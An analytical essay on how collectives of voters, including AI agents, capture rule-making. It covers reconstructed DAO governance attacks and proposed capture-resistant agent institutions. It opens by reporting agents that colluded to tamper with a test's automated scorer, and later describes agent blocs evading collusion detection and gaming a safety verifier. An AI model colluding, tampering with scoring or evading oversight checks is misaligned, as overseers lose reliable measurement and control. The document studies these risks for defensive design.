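Agents can discover a shared interest in manipulating how they are scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents that should have been working separately worked together on large projects to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' reasoning about the grader did not improve their scores.

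To test the connection directly, researchers could let groups of agents vote on their own scoring rules while tracking the real stock separately. They would reward half the groups according to the official score and half according to the real stock. If only the groups rewarded by the official score adopted a constant score of 100, the reward would be the likely reason. To find out whether agents would also rig such a vote, the researchers would have to give some members of a group a reason to oppose the change.

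## Attacks on voting in blockchain organisations

Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents would rig a vote on their own rules, but people have rigged votes in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules run as programs. A DAO is a group that manages money or software on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The known attacks on DAOs were planned by people, but they are still useful evidence about organisations of AI agents, because DAOs carry out any proposal that passes, much as Rehm's fishery does, and because attackers took real money.

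Most DAOs give votes to tokens instead of people, because one person can open many accounts. But people can buy and borrow tokens, so the franchise is for sale. According to Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a typical vote has four steps:

1. Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal, which includes the program that will run if it passes.
2. After a delay, the system records how many tokens each account holds. This record, called a snapshot, fixes everyone's voting power.
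3. Token holders vote for several days, or delegates vote for them.
4. If the proposal wins a majority and meets the quorum, its program waits in a "timelock", often for a day or more, and then runs.

Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, usually carry out these steps. Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity relies on them too.

Feichtinger and colleagues catalogued 28 incidents. Fourteen involved gaining control of tokens, nine exploited user interfaces or voters' habits, nine exploited faulty code and four involved bribery. Some incidents belong to more than one group. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues judged in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) that a different voting procedure would have prevented 16 of the 28.

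### Beanstalk's borrowed supermajority

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady value, and gave voting power to people who deposited assets with it. An ordinary proposal had to complete its voting period. A faster route for emergencies let a proposal run immediately if it was at least 24 hours old and had two thirds of the voting power behind it.

Stephens reconstructs the attack in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. On 16 April 2022 the attacker deposited enough to submit two proposals, one to donate $250,000 to Ukraine and another containing the theft. A day later the attacker took out flash loans worth more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the whole transaction is void unless the borrower repays the loan within it. The attacker deposited the borrowed money to gain about 79% of the voting power, then ran the second proposal, took the assets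 and repaid the loans.

To reach two thirds of the total, a newcomer has to deposit twice as much as everyone else combined. The attacker held 79%, nearly four times as much as everyone else. A 90% threshold would have required nine times as much, making the attack more expensive but not impossible.

*Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the blockchain analytics company PeckShield put the theft at $182 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) gives a loss of about $77 million, but counts only users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues estimate the attacker's profit at around $76 million.

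The attacker exploited the way Beanstalk's emergency route counted votes. The route calculated voting power from the deposits Beanstalk held when the proposal ran, so money deposited seconds earlier counted as much as money deposited for months. The 24-hour delay did not help because it came before the decisive votes. The attacker gained and used the supermajority in a single transaction, so nobody could respond in between.

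A snapshot of voting power taken before voting opened would have made the borrowed money useless for voting. But opponents who discover a harmful proposal after the snapshot can't gain votes against it by buying or delegating more tokens. This is a serious problem in DAOs where tokens count only if their owners have delegated them, and where the snapshot comes one block, or a few seconds, after the proposal. A snapshot also lets people sell their tokens and still vote, so they can support a harmful proposal without sharing the losses it causes.

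*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that after the attack, Beanstalk added a multisig, a wallet that acts only when several people sign. The signers can stop a malicious program, but they can also stop one that voters legitimately approved.

### Tornado Cash's replaced program

Tornado Cash, a service that obscures the origin of cryptocurrency payments, let a proposer change a proposal's code after the vote. As Composable Security's *Understanding the Tornado Cash governance attack* explains, a proposal is the address of a smart contract. Once the proposal passes, anyone can make the governance contract run the code at that address with the governance contract's powers.

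In May 2023 an attacker bought tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the token holders had already approved, but with an added function that let the new contract delete itself. After the proposal passed on 20 May, the attacker deleted the contract and put a different program at the same address. When the governance contract ran that program, the attacker gained 1.2 million votes, or 63% of the total, compared with about 700,000 legitimate votes.

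OpenZeppelin (2023) puts the theft at about $750,000, and Fortune (2023) puts it at more than $1 million. The attacker then proposed giving control back, and the proposal passed by 517,000 votes to zero on 26 May (The Block, *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control*, 2023). The attacker held a majority of the votes and could presumably have defeated the proposal, so the holders recovered their organisation only because the attacker allowed it.

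This attack exploited the execution step. A careful voter could have found the deletion function in the original code but could not have found the theft, because the program that carried it out had not yet been put in place. In Rehm's fishery, by contrast, voters could find the deferred removal in the code.

The best remedy is to record a fingerprint of the code when voting starts and check that the code still matches it before execution, as Ouroboros does with its own changes. The fingerprint has to cover every other program that the proposal calls, since an attacker could replace one of those instead. Even a harmless correction to the code then requires a new vote. Requiring the code to be public before the vote would have stopped Beanstalk's malicious proposal, which pointed to an address with no code when the attacker submitted it, but not the Tornado Cash proposal.

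### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound is a lending service with a token called COMP. Its rules already included a snapshot and a timelock. According to Compound's documentation, a proposer needs 25,000 votes, the snapshot comes after a two-day review, and voting lasts three days. A proposal passes with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour, then waits two days in the timelock.

In 2024 a large trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked three times for COMP from the treasury to invest in their own product, goldCOMP. Pahari and colleagues give these results:

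| Proposal | Submitted | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 | 6 May | 92,000 | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 279 | 15 July | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 289 | 24 July | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

The third request was worth about $24 million. Supporters cast 82% of the votes in its favour in the last 34 minutes of voting. Before then, the proposal had about 118,600 votes in favour, almost exactly as many as Proposal 279 had when it failed. Opponents who checked the tally earlier that day would have had little reason to expect the proposal to pass.

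Pahari and colleagues traced the votes in favour to 29 addresses. Together, these addresses held 853 COMP before late March and about 682,000 four months later. Most of the tokens came through exchanges, but the group borrowed 118,089 from Compound itself. Counting votes from a snapshot would have stopped the Beanstalk attack, but it did not work here because the group had assembled its votes before the snapshot.

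Low turnout made the purchase worthwhile. Feichtinger and colleagues found that an average of only 5% of all COMP was used in the five votes they examined up to March 2024. The group held more than 6%. Holders did respond to Proposal 289, casting 1.3 million votes in total, but the last-minute votes left them no time to gather more.

Winning the vote could also have made it easier for the Golden Boys to win the next one. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, says the group could choose who would vote with the tokens in its product. With the 499,000 COMP from the organisation's treasury added to the tokens it already controlled, the group would have had nearly 1.2 million votes, almost twice as many as its opponents had just cast, and would have captured the organisation.

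People dispute whether this was an attack. Humpy called the accusations unfounded and described the request as an investment proposal. The proposal disclosed the amount and the recipient, and the vote followed every written rule. Those rules let a buyer with under a tenth of the tokens direct the treasury, so this was an exploit only if Compound's designers meant to prevent that.

The proposer cancelled the transfer during the timelock, and in return Compound agreed to a programme that would pay COMP holders part of its profits. The group had taken control of the vote but did not get the money, though its members could benefit from the deal as large COMP holders.

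The snapshot gave the opponents some bargaining power. An hour after Proposal 289 passed, one of them submitted a rival proposal to give a community multisig control of the timelock. The snapshot for the rival vote was due about 44 hours later, while Proposal 289 had to wait 48 hours before it could run. If both went ahead on schedule, the snapshot would come about three hours too early for the Golden Boys to use the new tokens in that vote.

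### Later votes, higher quorums and vetoes

DAOs can prevent a last-minute win by keeping voting open longer when a proposal reaches its quorum late. Pahari and colleagues found that three of the 48 DAOs they studied, Angle, Origin and Frax, add two days in this case. Compound planned a similar extension in a later upgrade, described on the voting site Tally. The extension would have applied to Proposal 289, which had fewer than 400,000 votes in favour until the final 34 minutes.

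An attacker could avoid triggering the extension by reaching the quorum early. The group could have cast 400,000 votes early, enough for the quorum but fewer than the 633,636 against, and kept the other 282,000 for the last minute. The early votes would at least have warned the opponents. Lido, another DAO, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting, which stops late votes in favour. But opponents can then wait until that day to defeat a proposal, and supporters who have not yet voted cannot respond.

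If Compound had set the quorum high enough to stop Proposal 289, almost every ordinary proposal would have failed too. The quorum would have had to be above 682,191 votes in favour, but average total turnout in the first half of 2024 was 508,000, according to Goverland. Even with the quorum at 400,000, about 8% of proposals in the preceding year had missed it, and risk managers had to submit them again.

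Raising a turnout quorum would also help opponents who block proposals by staying away, but Compound has a quorum of approval, which counts only votes in favour. Proposal 279 missed it despite almost 700,000 votes, because most were against. Raising either kind of quorum gives more power to holders who never vote.

A high threshold can also give proposers a reason to choose different voters. On the Cardano blockchain, two groups of voters supported a proposal that combined a fee cut with higher memory limits. A third group, the pools that help run the network, backed it with only 34.5% of their stake, short of the required 51%. DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own* reported in September 2026 that the proposer then submitted the fee cut separately, because pools have no vote on that kind of change. This was a legitimate use of the rules, but it shows how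 proposers can determine who votes by choosing which changes to bundle.

Compound tried to raise turnout by delegating 250,000 COMP to eight active participants, and average turnout then rose to 713,000. But delegation gives a few delegates more power, and an attacker may be able to bribe them cheaply because they do not own the tokens they vote with. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that the ten largest holders already had more than half the voting power in 39 DAOs, or 81% of those studied.

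A veto has the strongest record against attackers who acquire tokens. Pahari and colleagues counted ten such attacks. Five failed, all in DAOs where a trusted party could veto a proposal or refuse to certify it. But somebody has to notice the attack. At Yuan Finance, the vetoer did not cancel the malicious proposal, and the attack succeeded. A vetoer can also overrule legitimate majorities, and attackers may try to bribe or capture it.

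After the dispute, Compound's voters voted 1,398,783 to zero to create a veto that would expire in February 2025. They renewed it only after it had expired. The renewed veto expired in September 2025, again before its supporters had secured an extension. cylon and PGov's *Renewing the Community Multisig* (2025) proposed extending the mandate of the multisig that holds the veto, but voters rejected the plan in October by 733,730 to 644,480. An expiry date limits how long a vetoer can abuse the role, but attackers can wait for the veto to expire.

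The timelock gives a vetoer time to act and users time to withdraw their money. Nine of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain have no such delay. The delay also slows the response to real emergencies, which is why Beanstalk had a faster route.

The three attacks exploited different steps, so no single technical check would have stopped them all:

| Remedy | Beanstalk | Tornado Cash | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
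| Snapshot before voting | would have stopped it | no effect on the replaced code | already in place |
| Delay after the final votes | only if someone could cancel | only if someone noticed the new code and could cancel | already in place, but nobody else could cancel |
| Extra time after a late quorum | no effect unless it also covered the emergency route | no effect | would have given opponents time |
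| Fingerprint of the code | would have blocked code added after submission | would have stopped it | no effect |
| Veto | only if used before the loan arrived | only if used before execution | could have stopped it |

### AI agents as voters, delegates and advisers

AI agents already take part in token voting. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), a survey of blockchain projects, lists ten in which agents participate in governance, including Governatooorr, a delegate built by Autonolas, and an investment DAO led by an agent. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes models that summarise proposals, recommend votes for different kinds of stakeholder and submit proposals to the blockchain. AgentDAO, covered in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), turns a plain-language request into an executable proposal.

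In the largest test of an AI voter, *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap, Lido and Aave. The agent cast no real votes. For each proposal, it read the text and data on the forum discussion, the votes and the market, then chose the option it expected to be best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choices agreed strongly with the actual results, whether counted by voters or by tokens.

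The agent's agreement with the majority is weak evidence of independent judgment, because the agent was given data on how voting had developed and how prices moved from three days before the vote to three days after. An agent could match the majority just by following these signals. An attacker could easily manipulate such an agent by casting early votes to create an apparent majority, or by filling the forum with supportive posts. To test whether the agent relies on these signals, researchers could run the same proposals again with the tally and market data hidden.

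None of these studies and surveys documents an AI agent manipulating a token vote, but they mostly describe what the systems are for and do not investigate suspicious votes. Such a case would also be hard to identify, because blockchain records link votes to addresses, not to whoever controls them. A program could operate 29 addresses without this showing in the record.

Agents could make some known attacks easier to carry out. Before robbing the DAO Synthetify in October 2023, an attacker spent two months submitting more than 20 spam proposals to find out whether anyone was watching. Nobody else voted on any of them, and the attacker then passed a malicious one. An agent could run the same test on many DAOs at once.

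An agent could also defend against this attack by reading every proposal, which few people have time to do. Some AI tools already flag proposals whose code differs from their description. But copies of the same model tend to share errors, so if many holders delegate to them, an attacker can test a proposal on a private copy before submitting it. At Tornado Cash, an agent that read only the description would have missed the self-deleting contract, and one that read the code would still have needed to check it again before it ran.

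## Proposed designs for agent institutions that resist capture

The Golden Boys nearly took $24 million from Compound without breaking a rule, because anyone with enough votes could direct the treasury. Several designs for agent institutions try to prevent this by removing some decisions from voters' control. They differ in which decisions they remove and who controls those decisions instead.

### Three branches and four clerks

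AgentCity, the blockchain economy that Ruan and Zhang proposed in April 2026, divides power among three branches. Agents write the rules for particular jobs, software carries the rules out, and people settle disputes and punish misconduct. Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose money if the agent misbehaves.

The rules also come in three tiers. Foundational contracts set the economy's purpose and hard limits, and meta-contracts set the procedures for each branch. People write both, and agents can't change either. Agents control only the operational contracts, which divide a job into tasks and give each task a budget, a deadline and a quality standard. They therefore can't change how the system scores them, so they could not vote themselves a constant score of 100.

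Four clerks run the legislative process. They are AI agents that the system supplies from the start, and they can't vote, propose rules or hold deposits. Each controls a step that a bloc would want to control:

| Clerk | Job | What a corrupt clerk could do |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | checks identities and links agents to their owners | admit a bloc's agents and keep out its opponents |
| Speaker | runs the debate and keeps minority options on the ballot | leave out an option that would have won |
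| Regulator | publishes evidence before the debate and inspects the process | select misleading evidence |
| Codifier | turns the approved proposal into a contract | add a hidden clause |

A proposal becomes a contract in six stages:

1. At least five agents sponsor it.
2. The Regulator publishes performance data, the agents take a straw poll, and they debate for up to three rounds in random order.
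3. The agents rank all the options, and at least 60% of them must take part. The option that wins the most head-to-head contests is approved.
4. A program checks the approved option against the constitution, including its budget and whether agents with the necessary skills exist.
5. The Codifier fills in a contract template with the approved terms.
6. Another program compares each term of the contract with the proposal and rejects any mismatch.

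For a large job, the agents repeat the process for each part until every task is small enough for one agent. Agents then bid for the tasks.

The 60% requirement is a participation quorum, so opponents may be able to block a plan by not voting. A plan that misses the quorum can be resubmitted only once, with substantial changes, so opponents who prevent a quorum twice defeat it.

The constitutional check in stage 4 does not look for favouritism. A bloc could write the skill requirements for well-paid tasks so that only its own members qualify. The Regulator does enforce a fairness score, which is 1,000 when all agents get equal shares of the tasks and 0 when one agent gets everything. It is based on *H*, the sum of the agents' squared shares:

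score = 1,000 × (1 − (*H* − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*))

The minimum score is 600. If three of fifteen agents split all the tasks equally, *H* is one third and the score is 714. The rule therefore stops one agent from taking nearly everything but allows a bloc of three to do so.

Ruan and Zhang treat the clerks as trusted, but they examine what a corrupt Codifier could do if it compiled contract code. It could add a hidden branch that runs only on a particular input. Automatic checks of the code's structure would miss the branch, and Ruan and Zhang estimate that human reviewers would catch it 30% to 50% of the time. If the separate program that compiles the code were also corrupt, the branch would survive the other 50% to 70% of the time. Limiting the Codifier to templates that people have already checked would reduce this risk.

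### Looking for blocs in the ballots

AgentCity looks for blocs by comparing how agents rank the options. One of its measures, Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings are identical and averages about 0 when they are unrelated. The system flags pairs of agents whose rankings are too similar, and delays a proposal if a flagged bloc has enough votes to affect the outcome.

This works poorly on short ballots. Five options allow only 120 different rankings, so if 100 agents ranked them at random, about 41 of the 4,950 pairs of rankings would match exactly. Copies of one model might also rank options alike just because they have the same preferences.

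A bloc could avoid detection by agreeing only on its first choice and ranking the rest at random. Ruan and Zhang plan to test this tactic. They concede that agents who coordinate only on important votes might never be detected.

### Making capture cost more than it yields

Ruan and Zhang's standard for a vote is that manipulating it should be expected to leave the manipulator worse off. Because of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, they do not promise a vote that nobody can manipulate.

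Suppose ten agents decide by simple majority, and each has paid a deposit of 200. Four of them want a rule that would bring them a total of 400 each season, and they need to buy two more votes. Auditors catch vote-buying 40% of the time. When they do, they confiscate the deposits of everyone involved and cancel the rule before it pays out. Selling a vote therefore carries an expected loss of 80, so the four offer 100 per vote.

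The four spend 200 on votes and stand to lose another 320 on average, which is 40% of their combined deposits, for an expected cost of 520. The rule survives 60% of the time, so their expected gain is 240 for every season it would stay in force.

| Seasons until repeal | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 520 | no |
| 2 | 480 | 520 | no |
| 3 | 720 | 520 | yes |

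The deposits are large enough to deter a rule that lasts two seasons but not one that lasts three. If the four could also make their rule hard to repeal, almost no fixed deposit would deter them. The cost test therefore works best when agents can't change the amendment rules, as in AgentCity.

Ruan and Zhang calculate deposits for a different offence, cheating on a task. Their condition for deterring it is

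*P* × *s* × *r* > *δ* × *V*

where *P* is the chance of detection, *s* is the deposit, *r* is the share of it that the cheater loses, *V* is the value of the whole job and *δ* is the share of that value the cheater could take. They set *P* at 0.805 and *r* at 0.33. A cheater who could take all of a $100,000 job would then need to have deposited at least $376,000. The smallest deposit in their prototype, worth $0.38, deters only gains below about ten cents.

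The detection rate of 0.805 is based on the assumptions that three agents perform the same task, each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle fault, 12% of agents are willing to collude, and the chance of detection is zero if two of the three collude. Ruan and Zhang do not calculate a comparable rate for rigged votes, so nobody can yet tell whether AgentCity's legislature meets their standard.

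Deposits that are too small make it cheap to buy influence. Registering an agent in the prototype takes a refundable $2.50, so an owner could supply all five sponsors for a proposal by depositing $12.50. But large deposits favour the rich. At 10% annual interest, tying up $376,000 costs about $103 a day, and Ruan and Zhang warn that this could leave the most valuable work to well-funded owners. They suggest letting small owners pool their deposits.

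The people who judge the agents also pay deposits. On a seven-member panel overseeing a $100,000 job, each member deposits $14,286, and Ruan and Zhang estimate that bribing the necessary five would cost at least $71,430. They call bribery irrational at that price, but an attacker who could take the whole $100,000 would still make $28,570. The panel can also amend the constitution, and that power may be worth much more to an attacker than any one job.

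All of AgentCity's claimed benefits are hypotheses. The April 2026 paper reports only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The main experiments, still in progress, were planned with 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial from the start, and a later bloc of five instructed to submit identical rankings. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is the easiest kind of bloc to detect, so catching it would be weak evidence that the system could catch one that hides its coordination. The design also assumes that most human owners act in good faith, and it has no remaining defence if the panel is corrupt and most agents are hostile.

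### Which rules to entrench, and who enforces them

AgentCity protects all its procedural rules in the same way. A more flexible institution could make some rules slightly harder to change and others nearly impossible to change. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) treats the degree of entrenchment, meaning how hard a rule is to change, as a design choice. It argues that existing frameworks can express different levels of protection but offer no theory of which rules belong at which level. The paper is a research agenda, so it illustrates the idea with an invented example instead of an experiment.

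In the example, four agents represent an office building's operator, its tenants, the power grid and a carbon budget. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26 °C, and the tenants' agent may accept one extra degree in return for payment. An entrenched rule forbids temperatures above 28 °C in occupied rooms. Changing an ordinary rule requires the recorded consent of the parties it binds, while changing an entrenched rule requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party and a person's approval.

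The 28-degree limit protects people outside the negotiation, including those especially vulnerable to heat. Without it, the agents could trade away those people's safety. This is a good reason to entrench a rule, and it would also apply to the lake, where a vote for a constant score harmed the owners of the fish.

A simulation of the building, called the verifier, enforces the rules by checking every command before it reaches the equipment. On a hot afternoon, the grid's agent offers to pay for a 120-kilowatt cut in electricity use. The operator's agent earns more for a bigger cut, so it proposes to save 150 kilowatts by letting rooms get warmer. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5 °C, or 28.5 with its one-degree margin of error, and blocks the plan. The operator's agent then proposes a smaller cut with some cooling beforehand. The predicted peak falls to 26.9 °C, or 27.9 with the margin,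 and the verifier allows it.

Ghoroghi would block an action in advance if its harm is immediate, falls on people who can't renegotiate, and can be checked in time. The carbon budget relies on a later audit, because one afternoon's emissions add little carbon and the forecasts are uncertain.

Anyone who controls the verifier's margin can weaken the 28-degree limit without amending it. With a margin of 0.4 degrees, the operator's first plan would have stayed within the limit, at 27.9 °C, and only the ordinary rule would have stopped it. With a margin of 1.2 degrees, the verifier would have blocked the second plan as well. Ghoroghi proposes to recalculate the margin every week from the verifier's past errors, keep public records and let agents appeal to human auditors. An agent might still be able to shrink the margin by keeping the building unusually predictable for a week before a risky plan.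 The agenda lists how to govern the verifier among its twelve open questions.

### A committee with reserved seats

An institution can also reserve votes for members it trusts. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) simulates a public process for revising the written values that developers use to train an AI model. The simulated participants represent citizens, not AI agents, and act according to fixed probabilities.

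Each simulation run has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers hold 25 of the seats, and citizens drawn at random hold the other 25 for all 100 rounds. Citizens propose 20 provisions a round, and a provision passes if at least half the committee votes for it. Honest members are right 85% of the time about whether a provision is harmful. Bad members vote for harmful provisions 95% of the time. The simulation assumes every developer is honest.

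Beltoft and colleagues counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless, and called the process robust if at least 95% of runs succeeded.

| What bad citizens do | Largest share of bad citizens at which the process is robust |
|---|---|
| propose harmful provisions | 55% |
| half propose harmful provisions, half make false claims | 65% |
| flood the committee with false claims of disagreement | 80% |

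The voting probabilities explain why the process tolerates so many bad citizens. If the committee has *b* bad members, a harmful provision gets an average of

0.95*b* + 0.15(50 − *b*) = 7.5 + 0.8*b*

votes. It reaches the necessary 25 when *b* is about 22. With 25 honest developers, 22 of the 25 citizens on the committee would have to be bad.

The process stops being robust well before 88% of citizens are bad, partly because one unlucky draw can affect a whole run. When 60% of citizens were bad and proposed harmful provisions, 98% of the provisions in the median run were harmless, but 27% of runs failed.

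The reserved seats protect the process only as long as the developers are honest. By the same formula, 25 bad developers would give a harmful provision 27.5 votes on average, enough to pass it even if every citizen were honest. Giving developers more seats protects better against bad citizens but makes the process depend more on the developers' honesty. When at least three quarters of citizens were bad, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% if they held half, and 0% if they held a quarter.

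The 80% figure for flooding is less reassuring because it ignores useful provisions that never get a vote. The committee can handle 20 items a round, and new proposals alone fill that capacity. Even with no bad citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and 77% of harmless proposals had passed. Across all the flooding runs, an average of only 40% of them passed. Bad citizens in the simulation also act independently, whereas AI agents with a shared message channel could coordinate.

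### Editing only one's own part of a rule

A bloc gains less from controlling the vote if a rule change can affect only the member that proposes it. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) describes such a system for organisations that share a public rule but keep their evidence private.

One such rule limits the voltage on transistors in spacecraft to 80% of their rating, or lower if radiation tests require it. For a transistor rated at 90 volts, the 80% limit is 72 volts. But in a NASA test with one control setting at zero, some of these transistors failed a little above 65 volts, and at the next setting the safe limit was 55. A company with private results like these could add a stricter limit for that transistor without publishing the test.

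The company can change the shared model only by filling in a short form that names the part, the conditions and the new limit. A neutral acceptance body calculates the edit from the form, checks it on every valid input and writes it into a section reserved for that subject. The edit can't change decisions about other parts, and withdrawing it restores the earlier model exactly. The company can hide information only in the values on the form, whereas free-form edits in a pilot could hide thousands of bits.

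In O'Hare's design, evidence rather than a vote among the companies determines which edits are accepted. A program on a company's own premises proposes an edit only if the edit corrects enough of that company's records, and the acceptance body then tests the result on reference records that no company chose. With majority voting, companies could impose a harmful limit on a rival's part, and with a unanimity rule, a single mistaken company could block a correct edit. The design gives considerable power to whoever compiles the reference records, which do not exist yet.

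With 30 records per company, the system made the right decision 96.6% of the time on artificial data, compared with 91.7% for the unedited rule. The test favoured the system, because O'Hare drew the hidden corrections from the same set of forms that the program searched.

The forms can only make a rule stricter, so companies can't use them to relax a public rule that is too cautious. The method also performed worse when all the companies needed the same correction. It would be hard to apply to an amendment rule, because a body can't use different voting thresholds for different members.

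### What the safeguards leave open

Together, the designs cover every step of a rule-making procedure, but each safeguard leaves a way around it or depends on someone the design trusts:

| Step | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise | Ruan and Zhang: a deposit and a named owner for every agent | a rich owner can register many agents |
| Proposal | O'Hare: a fixed form for every edit | members can't propose a change the form doesn't allow |
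| Agenda | Ruan and Zhang: minority options stay on the ballot | each option is still a bundle of tasks and budgets |
| Information | Ruan and Zhang: an evidence briefing before the debate | the Regulator chooses the evidence |
| Quorum | Ruan and Zhang: 60% participation | opponents can stay away |
| Count | Beltoft and colleagues: seats for trusted members | those members may not deserve the trust |
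| Execution | Ghoroghi: a check before any command runs | the check's margin can be wrong |
| Later amendment | Ghoroghi: consent from every class of party | each class can block a needed correction |

### Fixed rules and the people who write them

AgentCity's finances illustrate both sides of the argument over fixed rules. In Ruan and Zhang's example, the economy completes 100 jobs a month, each worth $10,000. The treasury would take in about $51,000 and pay out about $98,700, including $97,000 in bonuses for agents with good reputations. People set the fees and the bonus rate, and agents can't change either.

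If agents could vote on the bonus rate, those with good reputations would have a reason to keep it high until the treasury ran out. But people chose the rate that caused the deficit, and an agent that notices the problem can't fix it. The human panel could just about balance the budget by halving the rate, if it acts in time.

Supermajorities involve a similar trade-off. Suppose each of ten independent voters has an 80% chance of supporting a needed correction and a 30% chance of supporting a harmful change.

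| Votes required out of ten | Chance that the correction passes | Chance that the harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 4.7% |
| 7 | 88% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 68% | 0.16% |
| 9 | 38% | 0.014% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.0006% |

Raising the threshold from six votes to seven removes about three quarters of the risk from the harmful change and blocks few corrections. Raising it from eight to nine blocks many more corrections to remove a risk that is already small. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful change could not be reversed. No threshold helps if the voters are copies that always vote alike, which is a reason to give someone outside the body a say.

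That outsider then becomes a target: in AgentCity, an attacker who can't change the procedural rules through the legislature would try to influence the panel. The people who write the first rules also hold a power that no member gave them. Beltoft and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because no procedure can authorise its own founders.

Someone usually has the power to change even rules that seem permanent. For example, somebody revised the supposedly untouchable principles of Ouroboros between versions. It is safer to name the person or group with that power and publish each change than to describe the rules as permanent.

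Members could also help change fixed rules without controlling the result, by proposing amendments that an outside panel must answer with reasons. Beltoft and colleagues suggest keeping minority versions of disputed provisions in the constitution. This would give later members a ready alternative and let auditors see whether one group keeps losing, a possible sign of capture. In their own simulation, however, a fifth of newly settled provisions become permanent, and nobody can dispute them even if they are harmful.

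Another option is to delay amendments until members can't predict who will benefit. Ghoroghi draws on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1962 that people agree on rules more easily when they don't know how those rules will affect them. This may work less well for agents with fixed roles, since an agent representing a building's operator can expect to want looser temperature limits next year too. A delay would also slow urgent corrections, as it does in blockchain organisations.

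Strong protection is most justified for the rules on who can vote, how votes count, how the system scores agents and who enforces the result, because a bad change to any of these can remove the means of reversing it. A bad catch limit does less lasting damage because the next vote can correct it, so protecting catch limits just as strongly would mostly preserve mistakes.

Researchers could test this by giving groups of agents an economy with AgentCity's deficit built in. Some groups could change the bonus rate themselves, some would have to wait for a human panel to change it, and others could propose a change for the panel to approve. Researchers could then compare how quickly each arrangement fixed the deficit and how often the agents who received bonuses blocked the repair, which would add measurements to a dispute that has so far relied on argument.
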